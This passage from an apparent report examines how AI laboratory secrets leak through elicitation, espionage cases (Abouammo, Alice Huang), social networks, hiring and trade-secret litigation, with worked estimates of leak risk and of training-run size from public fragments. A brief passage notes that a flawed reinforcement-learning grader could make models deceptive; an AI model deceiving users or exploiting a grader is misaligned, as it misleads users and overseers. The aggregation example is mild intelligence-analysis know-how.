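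Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for the legal site Lawfare in 2017, saw the vague duty to cooperate as a shift from defending against foreign spies to helping China's own. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that Beijing did not and would not ask Chinese companies to spy. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreign critics overrate the law's text, partly because the authorities can pressure people without it. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, similarly argued in discussing the telecoms company Huawei that no independent court would protect a company that refused to cooperate. On either view, the state's practical power over people and companies within its reach matters more than article 7. That power is much weaker over an engineer in San Francisco with no family or property in China.

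### Questions that sound like small talk

A service may not need to recruit people who will talk anyway. In its public leaflet on elicitation, the FBI explains that the technique exploits good manners. People like to be helpful, to seem well informed and to correct mistakes. An engineer who hears a stranger confidently misstate how models are trained may correct the stranger before wondering why the subject came up. The FBI suggests giving a vague answer or changing the subject, then reporting the conversation to the employer.

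OpenAI's playground scenario, which Mint republished from the *Wall Street Journal*, works this way. Any parent might ask the stranger's questions, so only a pattern in them could make the employee suspicious. Even an innocent answer can be informative, as when a researcher reveals the end date of a training run by saying she will be free after the 20th, when the big job on the cluster finishes.

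The company's leaders have also told staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. An eavesdropper doesn't have to ask any questions, and the people at the next table would probably not notice. OpenAI's trainers tell a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A blonde woman came to his hotel room with champagne. When he turned her away, the spies sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. Spies can use a romantic approach to draw out information, recruit someone or gather material for blackmail. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the *Journal* that spies may be collecting personal secrets to use as blackmail.

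Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. These are also training scenarios, not confirmed incidents, and the *Journal* learned of them from people familiar with the sessions. OpenAI began giving the warnings before the FBI arrested Alfozan over the hidden recording device.

Elicitation produces fragments of information that are hard to check when the listener cannot ask for documents. The speaker may be boasting, out of date or wrong, and a collector without technical training may not recognise a useful remark. Much of the same information also spreads among friends and at parties with no spy involved.

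### Ahmad Abouammo and the Saudi official

Twitter hired Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. The job brought him into contact with Bader Binasaker, whom the Federalist Society's case summary describes as a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Meeting such people was part of his work, so neither he nor Twitter had much reason to find the first contact strange.

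In December 2014 Binasaker met Abouammo in London and gave him a Hublot watch that prosecutors valued at $42,000. Within about a week, according to the evidence against him, Abouammo used Twitter's internal tools to look up an anonymous critic of the Saudi royal family. He had access to email addresses, phone numbers and data that could show where a user was connecting from. Binasaker then sent money to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Reuters reporter Nate Raymond describes two transfers of $100,000, while *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary for federal public defenders, puts the total at $300,000.

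Abouammo left Twitter in 2015 and set up a social-media consulting business in Seattle. When two FBI agents came to his house, he denied giving the Saudis confidential information and said the money was for consulting. They asked for proof, so he made a false invoice and emailed it to one of them.

A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months. The charges included conspiracy to commit fraud and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, according to extracts from the appeal ruling in Reason (2024). Unlike economic espionage, the second offence doesn't require a trade secret. Prosecutors have to prove that someone agreed to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general.

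In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the former Twitter employee's convictions but threw out his sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his obstruction conviction. Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, explains that prosecutors should have charged him in Seattle, where he made the false invoice, rather than in California. That appeal concerned only the invoice, so the jury's finding that he acted as a Saudi agent stands.

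Prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, an engineer named Ali Alzabarah, of viewing data on more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia before they charged him, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the Saudis recruited both Abouammo and Alzabarah, who had very different jobs at the company, within about a year.

### Alice Huang and the head of Nvidia

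The largest recent scandal of this kind involves Nvidia, a supplier rather than an AI laboratory, which designs the chips that many laboratories use to train their models.

Swan, Haberman and colleagues, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, reported for the *New York Times* in October 2026 that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset sending information to Beijing. She was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents their computing power to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. They also reported that American surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Their sources had been briefed on the surveillance and spoke anonymously because it is classified. According to International Business Times' *Jensen Huang Admits Affair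 as Nvidia Board Opens Probe*, officials believe the Ministry of State Security recruited her to collect information about Jensen Huang and possibly to influence decisions about advanced chips.

President Trump learned of the findings about a year before the article appeared and chose not to act on them. Officials did not believe then that Jensen Huang knew Alice Huang was gathering information, though some have since come to doubt it. He received no defensive briefing, the officials' term for a warning to someone a foreign service may be targeting, and Swan and colleagues could not establish why. Such warnings are commonly withheld because they could alert the person under surveillance, and a warning to him might have reached her. Nvidia said it was confident that the government would tell it about any such threat.

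Nvidia also said that the two had ordinary business dealings and that customers like Megaspeed received no sensitive trade secrets. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg News in October that their contact was "completely normal". The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless smears and slanders". Megaspeed promised an internal investigation. Outlook India's *Alice Huang Reportedly In Beijing As Megaspeed Confirms Her Exit* reports that the company later said she had left in August 2025.

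On 8 November Jensen Huang told Nvidia employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming the woman. Prothom Alo's *Nvidia launches investigation into CEO amid reports China spied on him* reports that the board opened an inquiry but said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Huang resigned on 12 November, after the *Times* reported a second alleged affair, with an Nvidia executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Trump then lobbied the board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later. Yeni Şafak's *US DOJ has yet to determine whether Alice Huang is a Chinese spy* reports that on the day Huang resigned, Attorney General Todd Blanche confirmed that the FBI was looking into the matter, but said that neither he, the Justice Department nor the FBI's director had reached any conclusion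 about who Alice Huang was.

Jensen Huang gave his fullest account under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members questioned him privately for more than 11 hours. He said the affair had begun in late 2024 and ended around the start of 2026. He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) adds that he first learned of the suspicion from a newspaper article. He had held a federal security clearance but had not told the government or Nvidia's board about the relationship. He said his lawyers had advised him that he did not have to tell the government.

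According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members the day before the hearing that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. She did not get it. An intelligence service would have valued a source in that job, but she might have wanted it out of personal ambition. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, after Megaspeed obstructed inspections. However, Swan and colleagues found trade data showing that Megaspeed and its affiliates were still buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. Jensen Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he had seen no proof that Megaspeed was involved.

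Desmond Shum, a businessman who worked in China for more than two decades, doubts the espionage story altogether. In *Alice Huang*, Shum (2026) suspects that Huang was mainly a commercial fixer who arranged deals and may have fronted for investors who wanted to stay hidden. He thinks her business career before Megaspeed fits this explanation because it involved similar layers of intermediaries. The two explanations can overlap, since an intelligence service would also want to question a well-connected fixer. Outsiders cannot choose between them because the underlying intelligence is still secret.

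Nobody has publicly established what information Alice Huang passed on, if any, or what it was worth to China. The head of Nvidia may know how many chips a laboratory has ordered and when they will arrive. An analyst could use this to estimate the size and date of a future training run. He is much less likely to know the laboratory's data mixture or training settings. His phone and laptop may contain better evidence than anyone's testimony. AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) reports that when a senator asked him about the devices she had had access to, he said he had returned them to Nvidia and would "love to cooperate" with a forensic examination.

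## How information spreads through friends and open professional habits

An intelligence service may spend months cultivating an engineer to learn something the engineer has already mentioned to a flatmate. People who share such news usually regard it as shop talk and do not intend it to reach a foreign government, but they cannot control who hears it next.

### Houses, parties and group chats

The main evidence on how AI researchers socialise is a *Wall Street Journal* article of June 2025, republished as Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025). It describes a few dozen researchers whom Meta wanted to hire from rival laboratories. They all knew each other, and their loyalty to one another "transcends companies". While they weighed Meta's offers, they were "comparing notes, trading intel". Researchers from competing companies had lived in the same group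 houses in San Francisco, where they discussed published papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. The article does not report that anyone disclosed a training secret in these houses.

These houses also take in people from outside the laboratories. In 2021, about half the residents of one house, Genesis House, were AI researchers, including some from OpenAI. A German start-up founder who stayed there for a couple of months joined its reading group and learned about the latest advances. The economics blog Noahpinion calls the few streets where these houses, cafés and bars cluster "an urban economist's dream".

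Some of the industry's leaders have had similar ties. When the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. According to To Vima, the later split between OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of debates that Amodei and others held in a San Francisco townhouse. The industry is so small and concentrated that some couples surely work for competing laboratories. But nobody has published a count, and any claim about what they tell each other is an assumption.

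University friendships also cross company lines. Dow Jones gives the example of Bill Peebles and Tim Brooks, doctoral students at Berkeley who later led a video project together at OpenAI, before Brooks left for Google DeepMind. Shared languages create similar links. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, found in the 1990s that Chinese and Indian engineers in Silicon Valley had set up professional associations with members from many competing firms, largely to help each other find jobs, advice and investors. A researcher may well speak more freely in such a group, as people do among old classmates, but membership is not evidence that anyone has passed on a secret.

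Gossip at conferences is better documented. Mint's *The year in AI was crazy* describes the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's main conference, which drew more than 24,000 people to San Diego. Much of the activity took place at hundreds of happy hours and private dinners. Guests at one rooftop party chatted about the long hours at xAI and about foreign spies, who they thought were very likely inside the top laboratories. Others whispered about the "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently declared in a message to staff, although newspapers had already reported it.

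Two widely cited warnings claim more than this. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a spy could learn the laboratories' secrets at any San Francisco party. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, call Silicon Valley gossip "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about what is coming next in AI. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, and say that talking with friends at OpenAI helped persuade them as early as 2020 to work on AI and national security. They have seen more of this world than most outsiders, but they rely heavily on unnamed sources and favour much tighter security. Gossip can also be right about an upcoming launch without revealing anything about how the model works.

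Private group chats are even harder to study. In 2025 the news site Semafor described chats among technology investors, founders and writers, some with messages set to disappear. Many AI researchers presumably belong to similar chats, but outsiders can only guess what they say there about training.

Some contact between rivals is part of ordinary business. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) calls frontier AI "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", in which competitors invest in one another and use the same cloud providers. Competitors also share advisers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* cites people who told Reuters that, as the two companies prepared to sell shares to the public, executives at both pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans. Some banks put up internal barriers between the teams working for each company.

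### How a fact changes as friends retell it

Suppose an engineer named Ana works on the data for a laboratory's next model. Her team finds that saving most of the mathematical texts for the last tenth of the training run raises scores on hard problems by six points. This works only in large models, and repeating the same texts more than four times cancels the gain.

Ana tells her flatmate Ben, who works elsewhere, that she is finally getting some sleep because "saving the maths for the end" has worked. Ben now knows the method but not the size of the gain or the conditions. A month later, he tells Carla, a friend from university, that he keeps hearing that the order of the data matters, leaving Ana out to protect her. Carla then tells an investor that several laboratories are rethinking the order of their data, although Ana had mentioned only maths and only her own laboratory.

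Ana has never met the investor, and Carla may not know that Ana exists. If the laboratory later hears the rumour, it will struggle to trace its source. The investor may also hear the story again from another of Ben's friends and mistake it for independent confirmation.

Even so, the rumour may be worth something. In the earlier example of eight options at $20 million a trial, a random search takes 4.5 trials on average. Suppose a rumour points to four of the eight, with probability *q* that the right option is among them. A team that tests those four first needs an average of 2.5 trials if the rumour is right and 6.5 if it is wrong, which gives an overall average of 6.5 − 4*q*. A completely reliable rumour therefore saves two trials, or $40 million, compared with $70 million for the exact answer. A rumour with an 80 percent chance of being right saves $24 million. At 50 percent it saves nothing,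 because four options picked at random are just as likely to include the right one, and below 50 percent following the rumour costs more than searching at random.

Real chains of this sort are easiest to study in finance, because investigators can check who traded shares and when. In *Information Networks* (2017), Kenneth Ahern studied American insider trading cases and found that tips passed mainly between relatives, friends and people who lived near each other. On average, tips started with company executives and reached professional investors after three links. A tip that one company is about to buy another is unusually easy to retell accurately because it fits in a sentence. The news that one training method beat the others is just as short, but a detail like Ana's warning about repeating texts would get lost.

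### Why acquaintances carry new information

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explained why distant acquaintances can be so useful. Granovetter asked professional and technical workers in a Boston suburb how they had found their latest jobs. Of those who had heard through a contact, only 17 percent saw that person at least twice a week, while 56 percent did so occasionally and 28 percent once a year or less. Close friends tend to know the same people and so hear the same news, while an acquaintance belongs to another circle and can carry news between the two. In 2022 Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues tested the idea in experiments on LinkedIn covering about 20 million people. Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most, and the very weakest helped less.

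Technical methods may be harder to describe than jobs. In *The Search-Transfer Problem* (1999), Morten Hansen studied 120 product development projects in a large electronics company. He found that weak ties between divisions helped teams find useful knowledge but slowed them down when they had to absorb complex knowledge. Ahern's cases also suggest that people share a dangerous secret first with someone they trust. A training secret would therefore probably pass first to a close friend, who is more likely to hear the details, and then reach other companies through acquaintances, who hear a simpler version.

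This can benefit the region as a whole. Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in the Valley changed employers often and discussed technical problems with competitors' staff in bars such as the Wagon Wheel in Mountain View. The large computer makers of Route 128 kept their work in-house and expected loyalty. Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs between 1975 and 1990, three times as many as Route 128. Saxenian credits much of the difference to the Valley's open networks, but the two places also differed in other ways, including the products they made, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of conversation.

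Engineers can be careful about what they share in these exchanges. Eric von Hippel interviewed staff at small American steel mills for *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987) and found that they regularly gave technical help to competitors. They expected help in return, and they held back knowledge that would give a competitor a serious advantage. An AI researcher can judge what to tell a friend at another laboratory in the same way, but will find it much harder to foresee what a foreign intelligence service could do with the same information. The service also gives nothing back to the region.

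In Madan's *Silicon Valley*, a 2018 article about spying in the Bay Area, former American officials said the region's open business culture had encouraged a "softer" form of espionage aimed at technology. One said a spy need not be inside a company because "you just need somebody on the inside that you have access to." Another said the Bay Area at one point accounted for 20 percent of the FBI's active counterintelligence cases involving intellectual property. Most of the officials spoke anonymously, the FBI declined to comment, and the article predates the current AI boom.

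### How the risk grows with the number of people who know

If *n* people know a secret and each independently leaks it with probability *p* in a year, the chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, that is about 10 percent for 10 people and 63 percent for 100. If the secret matters for only six months, the exponent halves, and the risk for 100 people falls to about 40 percent.

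| People who know | *p* = 0.1% a year | *p* = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% | over 99.9% |

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets. The bottom row shows why a security officer would worry about this even if nearly all of those people were discreet, and would want fewer people to know the secrets.

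Nobody has measured *p* for AI laboratories. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it for large secret programmes that eventually came to light, including the surveillance Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. His lowest estimate, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret shared by 2,000 people would have less than a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year. But Grimes counted only public exposures, some of them by officials who risked prison. The rate at which engineers tell a flatmate something they shouldn't must be far higher.

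The formula also assumes that people leak independently of one another. Suppose instead that each employee of a laboratory has a 10 percent chance of leaking in one bad year out of ten, perhaps after a round of layoffs, and no chance in the other nine. The average is still 1 percent a year, but the chance that a secret known to 100 people leaks in any given year is only about 10 percent, because leaks happen only in the bad years. Other departures from the assumption raise the risk. Everyone who hears a secret can repeat it, so *n* grows, and people guard a secret less carefully once they think everyone knows it.

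Information leaked to a friend may also never reach a foreign state. If one disclosure in 20 eventually reached an intelligence service, the 63 percent in the table would fall to about 5 percent.

### What professional life gives away

Researchers also reveal information in public as part of their jobs. After a speaker presents a finished result at a conference, someone in the corridor asks what else the team tried, and an honest answer may identify an approach that failed. A podcast guest who talks easily about three methods but declines to discuss a fourth may show listeners which one matters. An employer that advertises for people with experience of a particular chip, or of medical data, hints at what it will build next.

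Professional profiles show who worked on what. When Meta's Llama 4 disappointed reviewers in 2025, some of its researchers removed it from their LinkedIn biographies, according to Dow Jones. Anyone who had saved the earlier profiles could have identified part of the team and seen which members wanted to distance themselves from the model. Such a list would be useful to a recruiter or to an intelligence officer looking for people with access and a grievance.

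Staff can also expose information by working where outsiders can see what they are doing. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that laboratory staff were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks and "just hacking away on them". He declined to name the laboratories to protect his sources. Aschenbrenner claimed that outsiders could read secrets through office windows. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI often kept the blinds drawn on their research floors, which suggests that somebody there took this risk seriously but does not show that anyone had looked in.

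### Putting harmless facts together

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from encyclopedias, public documents, factory tours and conversations. The government argued that combining public facts could itself endanger national security, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

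An analyst can estimate the size of a training run in a similar way. Suppose a planning application gives a new data centre 140 megawatts of power. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, cooling included, that is enough for 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 calculations a second. An engineer mentions in a conference talk that her company's large runs achieve 40 percent of the theoretical speed. Posts by two colleagues, one in March about starting something big and one in June about finally taking a holiday, suggest that the run lasted 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

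100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 calculations.

None of these facts is much of a secret alone. Together they show roughly what the laboratory spent and when to expect the model.

The analyst can then estimate the model's size and the amount of training data using a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the laboratory used 20 tokens per parameter, as Google DeepMind recommended in 2022, the model has about 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 32 trillion tokens. This estimate is much less reliable than the first, because many developers now use far more text per parameter, and in some designs only part of the model works on each token. The first estimate could also be wrong. If half the chips were busy with experiments, the training run was half as large.

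A short conversation could correct either mistake. The analyst now needs an insider only to say whether the run used the entire cluster, not to describe the whole project. An engineer might answer that harmless-sounding question without realising that it was the one fact the analyst was missing. One of the former officials in Madan's article described Chinese intelligence as "very patient in putting different parts of it together".

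### How laboratories came to publish less

For years, an analyst could have read most of this information in the laboratories' own papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave each dataset's share of the training mixture, and the learning rate and batch size for eight model sizes. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety.

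Google became more cautious about publishing at about the same time. In 2023 Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives that it was rethinking what research to publish because of how China might use it, The Washington Times reported. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities grade what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the companies and criteria also changed.

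Margot Wagner, a neuroscientist at her fourth NeurIPS, told Mint that big companies were less willing than before to share truly new research. One explanation in the article is that a paper is already several months old by the time anyone presents it. If a typical improvement gives a lead of only a month or two, that delay protects most of its value.

Rivals can also learn from what scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists were no longer publishing journal articles on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If a laboratory that publishes regularly on one subject suddenly stops, its rivals may likewise infer that the subject is worth investigating, even though they can't tell what the laboratory has found.

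### The case for openness

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data, which favoured larger models. DeepMind repeated the work with better settings and showed in 2022 that developers had been training models on too little text. DeepMind's balance was the better one in Gundlach's study. In 2024 a team from Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart and found that one of DeepMind's three sets of estimates was wrong. If OpenAI had kept its rule secret, the company might have kept using it for much longer.

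Safety research also needs outsiders who know how models are trained, since the way a developer rewards a model affects what can go wrong with it. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities jointly urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, and warned that some training methods could destroy it. No laboratory could have made this a common concern through private memos. Openness also helps with recruitment. Many of these researchers once expected to become professors. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compared biologists' job offers and found that companies that let them publish could pay them less. Ashwin Ramaswami, a start-up founder at the 2025 conference, told Mint he was inspired by how much people there still cared about discussing their work openly.

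Withholding results can encourage others to do the same. *Getting Access*, a post on the physicist Peter Woit's blog, describes a physics workshop organised by theorists associated with OpenAI. Some of its panels were for academics only, because many participants feared that people connected to the laboratories would take their ideas and develop them with better models and more computing power. Part of Woit's account is hearsay, but the fear is understandable when the laboratories can use whatever they hear from academics and academics cannot do the same.

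Foreign competitors also read published papers. When DeepMind published its correction in 2022, every developer in the world could stop wasting computing power in the same way, including those that had never published anything. Aschenbrenner cites the example of Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 wanted to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, but Leo Szilard persuaded him not to. German physicists made their own measurements, got a misleading result and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, since some German scientists understood that impurities had spoiled the graphite they tested.

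The comparison with AI is weaker now because Chinese and American developers both publish. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training methods in detail in 2024 and 2025, and American developers were free to use them. A laboratory that stops publishing keeps its discoveries to itself for a little longer and can still read what others publish. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to withhold its work, even if all would learn faster by sharing.

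Some findings are easy to classify as safe or unsafe to share. A test that reveals when a model is deceiving its users helps a competitor very little, while an exact data mixture helps it a great deal. Findings about reinforcement learning are harder to classify. If a team discovers a flaw in its grader, other developers need to know because the same flaw could make their models deceptive, but the warning would also spare a rival a failed training run.

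## Hiring, job changes and foreign staff

A laboratory that stops publishing still employs thousands of people who know its unpublished results. Any of them can leave, often for a nearby competitor. A new hire can also bring a rival tacit knowledge that conversation cannot convey, such as the skill of keeping a very large training run going.

### How fast the laboratories are growing

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. By March 2026 it had 4,500 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Mint's *AI boom?*. Its staff had doubled roughly every 11 months. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Comparable figures for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory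 are harder to find, because each is part of a larger company.

To reach 8,000 staff, OpenAI would have to add about 90 people a week for nine months, even if nobody left. By the end, 44 percent of its staff would have been there for less than nine months. If ten people checked the new recruits, each recruit would get about four and a half hours of checking. That is enough time to confirm a degree and call two former managers, but probably not to find out who owns a small consulting firm abroad. Rapid growth also makes suspicious behaviour harder to notice, because staff are used to unfamiliar faces and new recruits have to ask a lot of questions.

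Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an article republished by Mint that employers traditionally verify a person's identity and then trust their actions. He said this can miss a threat that develops later. Nahum has a product to sell, but Abouammo's case supports his point. Abouammo had worked at Twitter for about a year when the Saudi official gave him the watch, so no check at hiring could have found the gift.

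Growth also increases the number of people who know each secret, unless the laboratory deliberately prevents it. If one employee in 20 knows a secret, 225 people know it in a company of 4,500 and 400 in a company of 8,000. If each of them has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it, the risk of at least one leak within six months rises from 68 to 87 percent. The real increase is probably smaller, because many of the new staff work in sales or product development and have no reason to learn how the models are trained, but they may still know launch dates. OpenAI was also recruiting specialists in "technical ambassadorship" to help business customers, who will spend much of their time talking to outsiders.

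### People who are not on the payroll

OpenAI tells its employees to wipe whiteboards after use, in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. Cleaners enter empty rooms, and in many offices an outside contractor hires them. A cleaner with a phone could photograph a data mixture on a whiteboard without understanding it. The instruction is a precaution, and the *Journal* did not report any cleaner doing this.

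Data suppliers can learn much more. Companies such as Mercor and Scale AI find people to write sample answers, set tasks and grade a model's attempts. A supplier sees which subjects a laboratory is paying for, how much material it wants and what it considers a good answer. The supplier may also be doing the same work for the laboratory's rivals. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Other developers worried that Meta would learn about their plans. The people who write the answers each see only a small part of the work, but there are many of them and they often work from home.

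Investors usually learn about a company's finances and plans rather than its technical methods. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the American firm Coatue led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in early 2026. Large investors in private companies often receive forecasts, and some send a representative to board meetings. An American government committee can review even a small foreign stake in a company that works on critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, board observer rights, or access to unpublished technical information. Financial results do not count as technical information under these rules, but a computing budget would help an analyst estimate the size of the next training run. This is not evidence that GIC or any other fund collects intelligence.

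### What an employee may take to the next job

In much of the world, employers can use non-compete agreements to delay a departing employee's move to a competitor. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872, and a 2024 law extended the ban to agreements signed in other states. The main exception is for people who sell a business. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128 in Massachusetts, which enforced non-competes at the time.

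AI researchers use this freedom. All 11 of the people who founded xAI with Elon Musk have left, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Britain allows reasonable non-competes, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff there from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Much of what an engineer knows would be out of date after even six months, but in California the engineer can join a competitor immediately, while that knowledge is still current.

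Trade secret law still applies after an employee changes jobs. It protects a laboratory's specific unpublished information, but not the employee's general skill or what any experienced person in the field would know. For example, an engineer who has learned that sudden jumps in a model's error often come from bad data can use that knowledge anywhere, but the exact proportions of her old employer's data mixture remain its secret, even if she never wrote them down.

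Knowledge of failures is harder to classify. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's law, the results of expensive research proving that a process will not work can be a trade secret. Suppose an engineer's new colleagues propose an approach that failed at her last laboratory. She may disclose a secret if she warns them, but they may waste $20 million if she doesn't. She could also argue for another approach without giving her reason, and neither employer would be likely to notice.

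Employers have sometimes argued that a former employee cannot do a similar job elsewhere without using their secrets. An American appeals court accepted this argument in 1995, when PepsiCo kept a manager out of a job at Quaker for several months. A California court rejected it in 2002 because it amounted to a non-compete that the employee had never signed. Under the federal trade secrets law, a judge can restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

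Information can pass to another company during a job interview, before anyone changes jobs. Candidates want to impress the interviewer, and their most impressive work is often recent and unpublished. A company that interviews ten people for one post hears about the projects of all ten, though it hires and pays only one. Interviewers can reduce the risk by asking about published work or by telling candidates not to reveal anything confidential. If they instead keep asking why an approach worked until the candidate stops answering, the interview comes close to elicitation, whether or not they intend it.

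### xAI's cases against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges in the complaint that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares, and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

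Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which she signed with changes, gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. He could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, suppliers or customers, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was gone. Evidence of copied files allowed the judge to impose a restriction on his employment that a contract could not have imposed in California. The order also forbade him to use or disclose the information, though examiners can only check for files, not for what someone remembers.

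The order was temporary and did not settle whether Li had stolen anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate Li. xAI's case against him was still active in June 2026.

xAI's separate case against OpenAI failed. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI had made no allegations about what OpenAI itself had done. xAI tried again and focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted what Li knew about them. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret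 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, explains that she considered it routine to ask candidates about earlier work and saw no grounds to infer that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

Under the ruling, it is hard to hold an employer responsible if a candidate gives away something valuable in response to ordinary questions. But Lin warned that the opposite rule could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, which would make it much harder for honest engineers to change jobs.

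### Apple and OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets, not model training. The defendants include Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. OpenAI says about 400 Apple employees have joined it. Apple alleges that OpenAI used job interviews and new hires to get confidential information about product design, manufacturing and suppliers. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that Apple also accuses OpenAI of asking candidates who still worked for Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews. If that is true, the request went well beyond the routine questions in Li's case. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says Apple is treating ordinary interviews as theft.

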